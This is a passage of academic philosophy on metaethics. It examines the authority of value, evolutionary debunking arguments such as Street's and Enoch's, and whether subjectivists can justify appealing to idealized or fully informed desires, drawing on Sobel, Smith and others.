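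### Why care about goodness?

Shamik Dasgupta raised the problem of authority in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018). Suppose some things have a property that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and philosophers call it "goodness". The problem is to explain why anyone should care which things have this property, since its name doesn't give anyone a reason to care. If physicists discovered a new property of particles and named it "worth", nobody would have a reason to collect the particles that had it.

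Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, gives a football example that helps to distinguish a truth's independence of our attitudes from its authority over us. A striker is offside, roughly, if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a team-mate passes to her. Whether she is offside depends only on where the players are, not on what the referee wants. But people invented the offside rule, for a game they enjoy. The judgement that electrons are negatively charged seems independent of us in a further way, since nobody made up the category of electrons. Dasgupta argues that a judgement can reflect the people who make it through its concepts even when its truth doesn't depend on their point of view. A woman walking her dog past the pitch can also see that who is offside is an objective matter, and have no reason to care. So realists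 who say that truths about value are independent of our attitudes haven't yet explained why those truths should concern us.

A realist may answer that it is confused to ask what reason we have to care about goodness, because goodness is by definition what merits pursuit. This reply has some force. If a man admits that his toothache gives him a conclusive reason to see a dentist, he has already answered the question of why he should go. But the definition only tells us what a property must be like to count as goodness, and doesn't show that any independent property is like that.

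The realist is also unlikely to find a word that better accounts for value's authority. Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, argues that every normative word has both a mundane use and the special one that interests philosophers. One "ought" to do certain things according to the rules of a club. Keeping the queen early in a game "matters" for winning at chess, whether or not winning matters. Amusement may be a "fitting" response to a joke that is witty but offensive, though it would be wrong to laugh. According to Finlay, philosophers keep adopting a new word in the hope that it has only the special use, then move on to another when someone points out its mundane use. So a realist who says that agony *really* matters is only restating the idea of authority that the critic asked her to explain.

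She can fairly reply that basic notions cannot be defined in other terms, and that her opponents are no better off. Subjectivists think that liking chocolate gives a woman a reason to eat it, while Radioman's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios. They too have to explain why only some states provide reasons, and at some point they will have no further explanation to give. They do have a modest advantage, because the woman who likes chocolate is already drawn to it and so is less likely to wonder what it has to do with her.

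Other philosophers look for the source of authority in what people are doing when they choose. In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, McPherson (2016) explains the concept of what one practically ought to do in terms of the norms of an activity, selecting among options non-arbitrarily. Anyone engaged in that activity is subject to its norms, as a chess player is to the rules of chess. McPherson offers the analysis to both realists and their opponents. It captures the difference between deliberating and taking a tin of soup off the shelf, but a critic can ask why she should engage in that activity rather than a slightly different one, just as she might ask why she should be an agent.

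### Two oughts

Even if goodness has authority, some other property may have an equal claim to it. Justin Clarke-Doane arrived at this problem by comparing ethics with mathematics. Some philosophers think that every consistent theory of sets is true of some objects, though different theories are true of different objects. If they are right, there is little point in arguing whether a disputed axiom is true, since it holds for some set-like objects and fails for others. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) examines Clarke-Doane's suggestion that ethics might be similar. There would be "shgoodness" and "shobligation" alongside goodness and obligation, and a woman might know both that she ought to tell the truth and that she ought* to lie, where ought* is a different but equally real property. She would still have to decide what to say, whereas a mathematician who knew that an axiom held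 for some objects and failed for others could leave the matter there.

Matti Eklund objects that the mere existence of ought* needn't trouble her. Uncontroversially, some acts maximize happiness and some conform to certain rules. She can believe in both properties while holding that at most one of them is the property of being what she ought to do. Eklund also defines ought+, which is exactly like ought except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it makes no one hesitate to help. Eklund still thinks there is a serious challenge here, which he presented in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). It comes from concepts that guide other people's deliberation just as "ought" guides ours, but that apply to different acts.

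Clarke-Doane (2026) gives the current form of the argument in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Timothy Williamson's book defends the realist view that people often state mind-independent truths about what is good, and know many of them. Street had objected to similar views on the grounds that another community might use "good" for a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would determine whose use was better. Williamson replied that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths. Clarke-Doane agrees, and thinks this sort of realism is true and "cheap".

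But suppose that our word "ought" applies to killing one person to save five, and that the other community's word applies to letting the five die. The two communities may know everything about the properties these words refer to and still disagree about what to do. A visitor who has learned both languages knows that she ought to kill the one and that she ought* to let the five die, but she still has to decide which to do.

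Clarke-Doane grants that the visitor ought to do what she ought to do, but adds that she also ought* to do what she ought* to do. An expert on meaning could tell her which property her own word "ought" picks out, but her question isn't about what a word means. Williamson suggests that one community's property may be more natural than the other's, in that it matches a real division in the world, as being an electron does and being offside doesn't. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Eklund's book, in which two communities have different words for "tasty" and one of the words happens to match a real chemical division among foods. Nobody would conclude that the people who use that word have better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative word, the other community's property will be natural*, and the visitor still won't know which property to go by. A realist could also deny that there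 are any rival properties, but then the visitor may ask whether to go by the one that exists.

The most uncompromising reply is that there is no gap, because anyone who knows what they ought to do has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If it is a fact that this knowledge settles what to do, then there is another relation, settling*, between knowing what one ought* to do and action. If talk of settling instead expresses a practical commitment, then that commitment, rather than any further knowledge, closes the question of what to do.

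The argument becomes less convincing as it adds stars to more words. We can easily imagine people who live by a different "ought", but it is harder to say what settling* would be, and it may be as idle as ought+. Still, the visitor's problem doesn't depend on the later steps. She understands two ways of guiding her life, each right by its own standards, and she can't decide between them by learning more about either.

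This doesn't make subjectivism any more plausible. Clarke-Doane points out that the argument applies to any theory on which normative judgements state facts, including most subjectivist theories. A woman may know that she would favour moving to Leeds if she were fully informed and staying in Swansea if she were more coherent, but she would still have to decide where to live. The argument does rule out the realist's claim that normative facts can end deliberation where facts about attitudes cannot. If only a commitment can end deliberation, something in the agent's make-up is necessary on either theory.

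Clarke-Doane doubts that people need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that he is in danger and that she can reach him, but not that it would be good to help.

*A Menagerie of Duties?* reports that people who come to accept that there are no non-natural properties don't give up their normative judgements, much as Lenman imagined of Enoch. A realist can accept both observations by saying that the child's danger is the rescuer's reason and that an independent truth explains why it is one. But then the rescuer doesn't rely on that truth when she jumps in, and she would still jump in if she had never heard of it.

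### How would we know?

Independent values with undisputed authority would be of little use to people who couldn't find out what they were. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain how evolved creatures would have discovered these values.

Street's premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. On Street's account, selection acted on unreflective tendencies rather than finished moral judgements. A chimpanzee's tendency to treat grooming as calling for help in return is one example. These tendencies later shaped the judgements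 that people put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt called upon to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not have held it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the general outline being correct.

The realist has to say how these selective pressures relate to the independent truths she believes in. If she says that they are unrelated, we could have arrived at the truth only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. She may hope that reflection has guided us towards the truth. Street replies that people can assess their evaluative judgements only by means of other evaluative judgements, so if selection has contaminated all of them, it has also contaminated the ones used to assess the rest.

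The realist may instead say that our ancestors survived because they could recognize evaluative truths. Parfit suggested that humans were selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street thinks this is poor science. On her account, the judgement that one should return favours leads people who have been helped to help in return, much as a reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface. This response is useful whether or not the judgement is true. She considers her explanation simpler and clearer than the realist's, and better at explaining why people make these judgements and not others. Artiga (2015) disagrees, and argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the realist's explanation are flawed.

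Subjectivists don't have this problem, because on their view natural selection helped to determine what is valuable for us by shaping our attitudes.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, sets out a common realist response to Street's argument. The realist says that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and that it would be crazy to make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes. This response may show that Street's argument proves too much, but it doesn't explain how our attitudes came to match the truth.

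### Enoch's explanation

David Enoch tries to provide the missing explanation in *Taking Morality Seriously*. He assumes that survival, or something close to it that selection promotes, is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures whose evaluative judgements helped them survive. If survival is good, many of those judgements will be roughly true, such as the judgement that there is reason to feed a hungry child. This explanation doesn't require that our ancestors perceived goodness or that goodness influenced evolution. We can then improve on these partly correct judgements through reflection. Enoch admits that some luck remains, since selection might have promoted something worthless, but he thinks this is much easier to accept than a separate coincidence for every true judgement.

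The obvious complaint is that Enoch assumes an evaluative truth when the reliability of our evaluative judgements is in question. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, tries to avoid this by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection led us towards true judgements by giving us pleasures and pains and making us judge the pleasures good and the pains bad. If not, we are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that in either case evolution gives realists no new worry about moral knowledge.

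A Pebblesorter could reason exactly as Enoch does. She could assume that prime heaps are good, note that evolution made her species love them, and conclude that her species has been fortunate. Enoch can reply that her assumption is false, and it is if he is right about value, but she would say the same about his.

Nobody can check all their methods without using any of them, and people rely on their eyes when they test their eyesight. But vision can fail such tests, because someone who misjudges a step will fall. *Robust realism* (2026), a teaching handout on Enoch, draws a similar contrast between science, whose predictions and technology give it independent support, and deliberation, which has no comparable record. On Vavova's principle, the realist may still keep her confidence, because she can't independently assess all her evaluative beliefs at once. But she can't show someone who doesn't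 already share some of her values that evolution led her to the evaluative truth.

The necessity of basic truths about value doesn't help the realist much. Agony couldn't have failed to be bad, so its badness isn't a matter of luck. But our attitudes could have been different, as Street's lions suggest, and the realist wanted to know why the ones we ended up with are correct.

### The six charges again

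If the basic truths about value are necessary, realists can deny that value itself is contingent. But our concerns and our use of the word "ought" are still contingent, since we might have evolved to care about other things and might have used "ought" for another property.

Realism also offers a justification for basic attitudes that doesn't come from other attitudes, and subjectivism can't offer one. The nurse's concern is justified in this way if the badness of agony has the authority that realists attribute to it, though realists have not managed to explain this authority. Both theories leave their starting points unexplained, but that is not a good objection to either.

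Irrelevant causes of our attitudes are a bigger problem for the realist than for the subjectivist, because only the realist believes in a truth about value that our basic attitudes could have missed. Enoch's explanation of why our attitudes tend to match that truth reduces the luck the realist needs but doesn't remove it.

The realist does better with Parfit's man who cares only about people within a mile of his home. She can say that distance makes no difference to how bad a stranger's suffering is, so he is wrong however long he has reflected. The definition of realism doesn't guarantee this, because it could in principle be an independent truth that suffering is less bad beyond a mile. She relies on her judgement that there is no such truth, which few people would dispute.

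Nobody picks what is good at random or at will on either theory, although the visitor who knows what she ought and ought* to do may have to commit herself without a further fact to guide her. Her case also affects the charge about neutral observers. Realism seemed to give an observer with no concerns of her own a basis for preferring some attitudes to others, since she could see which ones fitted what is good. But if she is also neutral between goodness and its rivals, she will see that kindness fits one standard and cruelty perhaps fits another, and she will have no basis for preferring either.

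## Why use idealized attitudes at all?

Realists complain that agents merely happen to have the attitudes they do. That complaint remains unanswered even if realists can't explain the authority of value. Many subjectivists think they can answer it by appealing to idealized attitudes, since informed attitudes seem less arbitrary than a craving or a prejudice.

Idealization also allows moral attitudes to be mistaken. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticizes naive relativism, on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view, any moral attitude, however arbitrary, is right for whoever holds it, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be unnecessary. If value depends instead on what you would favour after learning more, your present attitudes can be wrong.

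Almost any departure from actual attitudes leaves room for mistakes about value. Sobel mentions the absurd view that privileges what people want on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat. Even that view allows for mistakes, since a man who never wears a hat could be wrong about what he would want in one. Subjectivists therefore have to explain why they privilege informed attitudes in particular, and Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that most of them can't.

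### The watch

Enoch's main example, which Sobel quotes, is about telling the time. Someone who relies on her watch can make it a better guide by charging the battery and having the mechanism cleaned. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and she would have no reason of this kind to charge the battery.

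Realists can treat an agent's attitudes like the watch. They think information makes the attitudes a better guide to what is valuable independently of those attitudes. Enoch calls this the natural answer to why anyone should consult idealized attitudes. Subjectivists can't give this answer, because they think the attitudes make things valuable, as the imaginary watch makes it three o'clock.

A subjectivist who hopes that idealization will answer the arbitrariness objection faces a problem, because idealized desires can seem arbitrary too. Suppose a woman wants to run a restaurant because she pictures long evenings with happy guests. If she knew about the early deliveries and unpaid invoices, she would want to teach cookery instead. The realist objects that she just happens to want a restaurant. But she also just happens to be someone who would lose interest on learning these facts, while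 her brother would become even keener. If her desire for a restaurant is too arbitrary to give her a reason, her informed desire to teach seems too arbitrary as well. A realist can say that the facts would help her see which career is more worthwhile, but a subjectivist needs a different explanation of why her informed desire is the one that counts.

### Better verdicts and ordinary practice

Enoch considers several reasons for using idealized attitudes. An obvious one is that using them yields better verdicts about what is good for people. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. A theory that relies on her actual desire implies that she would benefit from the marriage, but a theory that relies on what she would want if she knew more does not.

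Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealizing theories get every case right. But he thinks we still need a further reason to believe one of them, because in principle many different theories could give the same verdicts. Other critics go further and suspect that subjectivists have designed the procedure to get the verdicts they want. If a subjectivist adjusts her theory until it implies that the marriage would be bad, she seems to have known that already, and her theory doesn't explain how she knew.

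Sobel doubts that anyone would rig a theory in this way. Critics of full-information theories often complain that we can hardly ever tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted to guarantee certain verdicts would have chosen a more predictable procedure.

David Lewis had suggested another answer, that idealizing theories spell out what people already do. When someone can't decide whether she would be happy living abroad, she tries to imagine it in more detail, and she trusts her attitude more once she has. People are also most willing to treat preferences as authoritative in matters of taste, where they usually know exactly what the options are like.

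Enoch accepts this description, but thinks it matters why people behave this way. He believes that people ordinarily take some form of realism for granted. They imagine their options fully because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that this will help them find out which is better. So they treat informed attitudes as evidence about value, and the practice doesn't support the claim that these attitudes create value.

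A subjectivist can agree that ordinary thought mistakenly treats value as independent of our attitudes, and propose a revised notion of value that drops this assumption but keeps the practice of consulting informed attitudes. Enoch admits that his argument doesn't damage this proposal. He concludes that only revisionary theories are likely to have a good rationale for idealizing. Sobel notes that Lewis, Williams, Railton and Richard Brandt all meant their theories to be revisionary, so Enoch's concession covers many of his intended targets.

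However, the concession doesn't help much with arbitrariness. People had a reason to trust informed attitudes when they thought of them as evidence. The reviser keeps the practice of trusting them but removes that reason, so she still has to explain why informed attitudes are any less arbitrary than uninformed ones.

### Wanting something as it is

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the best reason to idealize. He asks us to imagine an expert test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers want her to know what each flavour is like, so they cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and check that the first spoonful doesn't taste of toothpaste. They can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer, and they could run the test double-blind.

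Enoch is therefore right that idealization is an attempt to take account of independent facts, but these can be facts about the options, including what it would feel like to live with them, rather than facts about value. Sobel finds the same thought in the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who connected a person's good with what she would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it.

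According to Sobel, a subjectivist cares about such forecasts because a desire formed without one is for the option as the agent falsely imagines it, not as it is. He doesn't deny that the woman wants, in an ordinary sense, to marry her sweetheart. But the marriage she has in mind differs from the one she would get, and we might later say that the one she got wasn't what she really wanted. If wanting something makes it good for a person, it is natural to ask whether she wants that very thing, and information helps to settle this.

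Jay Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, thinks this kind of reply assumes more than it seems to. Orthodox followers of Hume deny that any rational principle governs the content of desires, yet they dismiss desires that rest on misinformation. Jian argues that they can do this only by relying on a rational principle about which desires are feasible, and that this principle already constrains their content. If he is right, Sobel's subjectivist has accepted a small norm on desires, which rules out wanting what doesn't exist but falls far short of listing what is worth wanting.

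Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again argues that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses must say why they privilege some responses over others, since they rarely let all our actual responses count. Sobel does identify a distinctive class of desires, those that respond to what their objects are really like, but an opponent can still ask why belonging to this class should give a desire authority.

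Sobel can answer that the authority doesn't come from the information. Subjectivists already hold that wanting something makes it good, and the information only ensures that the agent wants the thing in question. This seems to me to show that idealization isn't ad hoc, at least in a theory of what is good for a person. But it also shows why idealization can't answer the arbitrariness objection. If information adds no authority, an informed desire has only the authority that wanting already had. A realist who thinks mere wanting is too arbitrary to make anything good has no reason to change her mind when the agent wants the same thing under an accurate description.

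Sobel mentions a different rationale that does address arbitrariness. In the spirit of Hume, one might say that the role of reason is to discover what is true. Desires can't be true or false, so reason can improve them only by supplying facts. Desires formed in light of all the facts would then be "nonarbitrary because they are influenced by reason as far as possible". Sobel sets this rationale aside because it doesn't match what leading subjectivists have proposed. Lewis, for instance, wanted the agent to imagine the options accurately, which doesn't require knowing everything.

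The phrase "as far as possible" also raises a problem. If Clippy were fully informed, reason would have influenced all its desires as far as it could, but would not have supported the goal on which its other desires depend.

### Means and ends

Telling Williams's thirsty man that the bottle contains petrol corrects only his choice of means. Subjectivists have a clear reason to want such corrections, because they help the man get something he already wants. The ice-cream test may work in the same way, if the taster had always wanted a flavour she would enjoy and was only unsure which it was.

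Donald Hubin proposed, in a paper that Sobel discusses, that subjectivists can do without hypothetical desires. On his view, value depends on what people actually want for its own sake, and facts matter because they bear on how to get it. If someone is disappointed with what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. His theory therefore has many of the same implications as theories that rely on hypothetical desires.

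Enoch thinks Hubin faces the same question as the idealizers. If only the agent's actual attitudes matter, why should her desires for things for their own sake count when her other desires don't? But this question has a good answer. Someone who wants to drink from a bottle only because she wants gin won't feel overridden if we take the bottle away and bring her gin. An agent who desires a means wants it for the sake of something else, and she would normally give up that desire on finding that the means didn't lead to what she wanted.

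Information can also change what people want for its own sake, and idealizing theories are meant to do more than Hubin's in such cases. Suppose two sisters who have never thought about pigs spend a month on a farm. Neither discovers a better way to get anything she already wanted, but one becomes fond of the pigs and starts to care what happens to them. The other learns just as much, in just as vivid detail, and remains indifferent.

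A realist can say that the fond sister noticed something that mattered, or that she was taken in by the animals' faces. For a subjectivist, facts about pigs count in favour of caring about them only if some attitude of the sister's makes them count. If she already cared about suffering in general, the month on the farm showed her another case of it, and her new concern has a justification. If she had no such attitude, the month produced her new concern without justifying it. She came to care because she was disposed to respond to pigs in that way, and she might have been disposed otherwise, like her sister.

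So when information changes an agent's basic attitudes, the new ones are no better supported than the old. A subjectivist may still prefer the new ones for Sobel's reason, that the sister now has real pigs in mind, but can't say that they have gained the kind of support the realist found missing. Making attitudes coherent doesn't provide that support either. It can show that a desire conflicts with the agent's other attitudes, but it can't supply support from outside them all.

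### A good that fits the person

Enoch also considers why people become subjectivists in the first place. He admits that if their reasons for tying value to attitudes favored neither actual nor idealized ones, better verdicts would be a good reason to choose the idealized ones. But he thinks their reasons favor actual attitudes. Williams held that reasons must be able to explain what people do, and those people are actual people. Railton thought it would be an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good if it failed to engage her, and Enoch takes this to mean her as she is now. On his account, subjectivists start with actual attitudes and turn to idealized ones only when the actual ones give the wrong verdicts.

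Sobel replies that neither philosopher needs to rely on actual attitudes. Someone who has never tasted butter pecan ice cream may not want any. But if she would love it once she tried it, it suits her, and she has no reason to feel alienated from it. Parents rely on this when they tell a child to try something because he might like it, and so do visitors to a town when they ask people with similar tastes where to eat. It would be strange to refuse to ask for fear that the answer would give you desires that weren't your own.

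Williams required that a reason be *capable* of motivating someone who deliberated soundly. He wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by the reasons they have, which would be impossible if a reason had to motivate the agent as she actually is. Sobel adds that counting every actual desire would be a poor way to avoid alienation, because people are sometimes alienated from their own desires. An addict may wish that he didn't crave the drug, and he is unlikely to see the craving as more truly his than what he would want with a clear head.

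Sobel has the stronger case in this exchange, but both philosophers assume that the idea that a good must suit the person has some merit. Peter Königs disputes this in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022). Subjectivists say that what is good for someone must fit her, resonate with her or not be alien to her, and this thought has come to be known as the beating heart of their view. Königs argues that nobody can state it satisfactorily, because no statement of it meets all three conditions required to support subjectivism, which he calls Distinctness, Exclusiveness and Explicitness.

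The claim that what is good for a person must be something she favours is explicit, but it more or less repeats subjectivism, so it can't be a reason to believe it. Many realists could accept the different claim that what is good for a person must suit her nature, since friendship suits sociable creatures whether or not a particular recluse wants any. The claim that what is good for a person must resonate with her relies on a metaphor that people interpret in different ways. Bruno-Niño (2022), in *The Power of Belief*, argues that something can resonate with a person through her beliefs as well as through her motivations. A realist could welcome that, because a person can believe that something is good whatever her attitudes towards it are.

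If Königs is right, Enoch can't use the idea of fit to show that subjectivists should start with actual attitudes, and Sobel can't use it to show that informed attitudes work just as well. They would need to argue from examples like the flannel pyjamas case, which don't depend on any general principle about fit.

Dale Dorsey thinks that the heart of subjectivism requires idealization, though not the kind most subjectivists favour. He thinks both sides have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in building a theory. Suppose a man sincerely says that his family matters more to him than his work, but cancels every holiday. We might idealize to work out what he already values, by asking how his conflicting attitudes fit together. Or we might ask what he would value after living many other lives. If the point of subjectivism is that his good depends on his own outlook, the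 first method has an obvious purpose, though it neither makes his outlook less arbitrary nor is meant to. The second needs a separate defence, because it could produce a man with a different outlook.

### Colours and practical problems

Some replies to Enoch reject the example of the watch. In *Normative reasons*, Jurjako (2017) compares reasons with colours. Suppose that a shirt's colour depends on how people respond to it. We can still specify the conditions in which their responses count. A white shirt looks orange under some street lamps, but it is still white because it looks white to people with normal eyesight in daylight. We can say this without assuming that daylight reveals a colour that is independent of how things look.

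Jurjako uses the comparison to support the revisionary option that Enoch left open. He also defends subjectivists who don't want to revise anything against Enoch's claim that ordinary talk about reasons assumes a realist picture. Jurjako thinks such talk assumes only that people can misrepresent their reasons, and a subjectivist can allow for that by distinguishing how someone responds now from how she would respond in better conditions.

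The comparison shows that a property can depend on our responses without depending on every one of them. It less clearly justifies appealing to *full information*. Daylight is a sensible standard for colour because everyone spends time in it and it lets us tell apart things that look the same under a lamp, but nobody has ever been fully informed. The standard for colour is also contingent, since creatures with different eyes might have classified shirts differently. This doesn't bother anyone, perhaps because whether a shirt is white doesn't determine what we should do.

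Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* offers a reason to prefer some responses to others. He calls his view paleo-sentimentalism because it comes from David Hume and Adam Smith. On his account, people who act on their immediate responses get into trouble by their own standards, such as ill health, garish wallpaper and broken marriages. They learn to discount some responses and defer to others. A perspective is ideal if adopting it most reliably avoids this trouble.

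Different problems require different perspectives. People who follow only their own interests and sympathies come into conflict, so in moral matters they do better to defer to an informed and impartial spectator. People who choose books and pictures badly get bored, so in matters of taste they do better to defer to an experienced and unprejudiced critic. In matters of self-interest, a person needs to gather information and think about her future desires. Kauppinen considers this breadth an advantage over Sobel's reply, which he thinks justifies at most one aspect of a theory of what is good for a person.

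This is a good answer to Enoch. It explains why people inform themselves before choosing, and it does so without assuming independent values or attributing realism to those people. Someone might object that it shows only why consulting the spectator is useful, not why his attitudes are the source of moral value. But Enoch asked which responses a subjectivist should choose, given that some responses are the source.

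Kauppinen's answer takes the agent's existing concerns for granted. Garish wallpaper is a practical problem for someone who dislikes looking at it. Clippy has practical problems too, such as running out of steel, and it would avoid them most reliably by taking the perspective of an expert in making paperclips. Kauppinen explains why agents with certain concerns should correct their responses, but he doesn't try to show that this makes the concerns any less arbitrary.

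### Too many lives for one head

A fully informed agent may also be impossible. Full-information theories say that one life is better for a woman than another if she would prefer it given a perfect forecast of both. She must therefore know what every life open to her would be like from the inside, and hold them all in mind well enough to compare them. In the 1980s and 1990s several philosophers, including Connie Rosati and Sobel himself, argued that this can't be done.

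Sobel gave the example of a first kiss. A woman would need to know what each of the many first kisses she might have had would have been like. But after she has experienced a few of them, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. The same problem affects whole lives. She would have to lack certain doubts to know what it is like to live in a cloister with unquestioning faith, but have those doubts to know what it is like to be a lifelong sceptic. Sobel later described the theory as stuffing very different lives into a single head, where they interfere with one another.

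If she lived the lives one after another and forgot each before starting the next, she would have nothing to compare at the end. If she then got all her memories back at once, she would remember the cloister as a sceptic, or her sceptical life as a believer, and her preference might depend on which life came last. The ice-cream testers dealt with this problem by cleansing the palate and changing the order. It is hard to see what could remove the influence of a life of faith while leaving her able to judge it.

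The problem is mild for choices about pyjamas and ice cream but severe for the choices people most want help with. It also bears on arbitrariness, because if the order in which the woman sampled the lives determined what she preferred, idealization would have *introduced* an irrelevant cause that her actual attitudes lacked. Sobel still thinks that informed-desire theories are the most plausible accounts of well-being, but he acknowledges that his reply to Enoch doesn't answer this objection.

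In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* (2016), Baker raises a different problem for theories that appeal to the choices of a perfectly rational, omniscient being. He argues that, with some qualifications, nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something while predicting whether she will do it. An omniscient being would know what it was going to do, so it could never deliberate about it. This is a serious problem if the ideal agent must literally know everything. Sobel's ideal agent may avoid it, because she needs to know what each option would be like, which doesn't obviously include knowing which she will pick.

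### Doing without idealization

Subjectivists could avoid these difficulties by giving up idealization. Eden Lin argues that subjectivists about welfare don't need it, and Sobel groups him with Chris Heathwood, who holds a similar view. On their approach, we can tell how well a life goes just by knowing which desires it satisfies or frustrates and how strong those desires are. Each life gets a value on its own, so nobody has to compare lives from the inside. The same is true of Jeremy Bentham's theory, on which a good life is one with a favourable balance of pleasure over pain.

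The standard cases look less threatening on this approach. The woman who marries her sweetheart satisfies one strong desire but then has years of frustrated ones, so her life contains less satisfaction than it could have. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may love it when he tries it, and his life then contains a satisfied desire that it would otherwise lack. A subjectivist can say this without asking what anyone would want under ideal conditions.

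According to Sobel, subjectivists who appeal to idealized attitudes and those who appeal to actual ones are closer than they appear, since both think the attitudes that matter are accurately informed about their objects. For example, a man with pineapple in his mouth knows what it tastes like, so his actual attitude toward the taste is informed. In *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, Lemaire (2016) holds that subjectivists should rely strictly on actual attitudes, but allows that people can criticize the attitudes they have.

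Subjectivists who take this route escape Enoch's challenge, but they can't use idealization to answer the arbitrariness objection. They have to say that an attitude can make things good for a person even if nothing supports the attitude. Idealizing subjectivists have to say this too, because informed basic attitudes have no more support than uninformed ones. Subjectivists therefore need this claim whether or not they idealize, and if it is true, they can answer the complaint about unsupported attitudes without idealizing.

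### What information removes

Some attitudes become less arbitrary when the agent learns more. A woman might refuse to help anyone from the village across the river because her parents told her, falsely, that the people there once poisoned a well. If her hostility depends on the story, she would lose it on learning the truth. The hostility was unjustified, came from a false rumour, and treated two villages differently although there was no relevant difference between them. A subjectivist can count losing it as an improvement without believing in independent values, because her mistake was about what happened to the well.

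Her childhood might instead have left her with a dislike of the villagers that doesn't depend on any belief about them. She knows the story is false and the villagers are much like her neighbours, but she dislikes them anyway. If she also cares about fairness, her attitudes conflict, and making them coherent may remove the dislike. But if the dislike is basic and fits with everything else she cares about, idealization has nothing to correct. It still has no justification, and people who don't share it would see no relevant difference between the two sides of the river. Subjectivists could already answer the charges of irrelevant causes and random picking for a basic attitude like this without appealing to information.

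An agent's informed attitudes are as contingent as her uninformed ones, because they depend on how she is disposed to respond to the facts. Her being well informed also gives a neutral observer no reason to side with her against Clippy, who is equally well informed. Idealization could remove the contingency only if it led every agent to the same attitudes, whatever attitudes they started with.

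## Would all idealized agents agree?

Michael Smith thought that they must, if anyone is to have normative reasons at all. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) and a paper called "Internal Reasons" (1995), he held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. But he thought it would be a disaster if what fully rational people want depended on what they happened to want beforehand. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes the central passage from the book, in which Smith calls the shape of a person's actual desires an "entirely arbitrary matter". Arbitrariness, Smith wrote, "tends to undermine any normative significance" that a consideration might at first appear to have. His argument is roughly this:

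1. If the desires of fully rational agents depend on their starting desires, they depend on an arbitrary fact.
2. Desires that depend on an arbitrary fact can't give anyone a normative reason.
3. So people have normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would have the same desires, whatever desires they began with.

The second premise is stronger than the sentence from the book, which says only that arbitrariness tends to undermine significance and so allows exceptions. Smith later dropped that qualification, writing in 1997 that arbitrariness "always undermines normativity" and that it is incoherent to think otherwise (quoted in Strandberg 2024, *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*).

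The conclusion doesn't imply that anyone has reasons. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) acknowledges that there may be no desires on which everyone would converge, and therefore no normative reasons. He calls his view moral realism, but it is an idealizing subjectivism in the sense used here, because he thinks facts about idealized desires make things valuable. He accepts the realist's complaint about contingent attitudes and hopes that idealization can answer it.

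### Making desires systematic

Smith took most of his account of rational deliberation from Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and finding means to ends. Smith added that the agent mustn't be depressed or apathetic. His most important addition was what he called systematic justification, in which the agent tries to fit each desire into a more coherent and unified set, mainly by looking for general desires that make sense of the particular ones. She drops desires that don't fit and acquires new ones that the general desires support. This resembles John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two support each other.

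In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) describes a case that fits Smith's hopes. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire about strangers. When they try to make their desires systematic, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish.

In "Internal Reasons" Smith tied rationality to agreement more directly. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, quotes him as saying that desiring alike is part of what defines creatures as rational, and that finding a coherent set of desires partly involves finding one on which other rational creatures would converge. If agreement is part of the definition, fully rational agents can't disagree, but then it is unclear whether anyone could be fully rational. Clippy might know everything and have a perfectly unified goal, and still not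 qualify because an equally informed and coherent Pebblesorter wants something else, and we would fail to qualify for the same reason.

An instruction to agree also doesn't specify what to agree on. If two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each intends to keep to whichever side the other would choose, they need something else to favour the left or the right.

### Beer, wine and fashion

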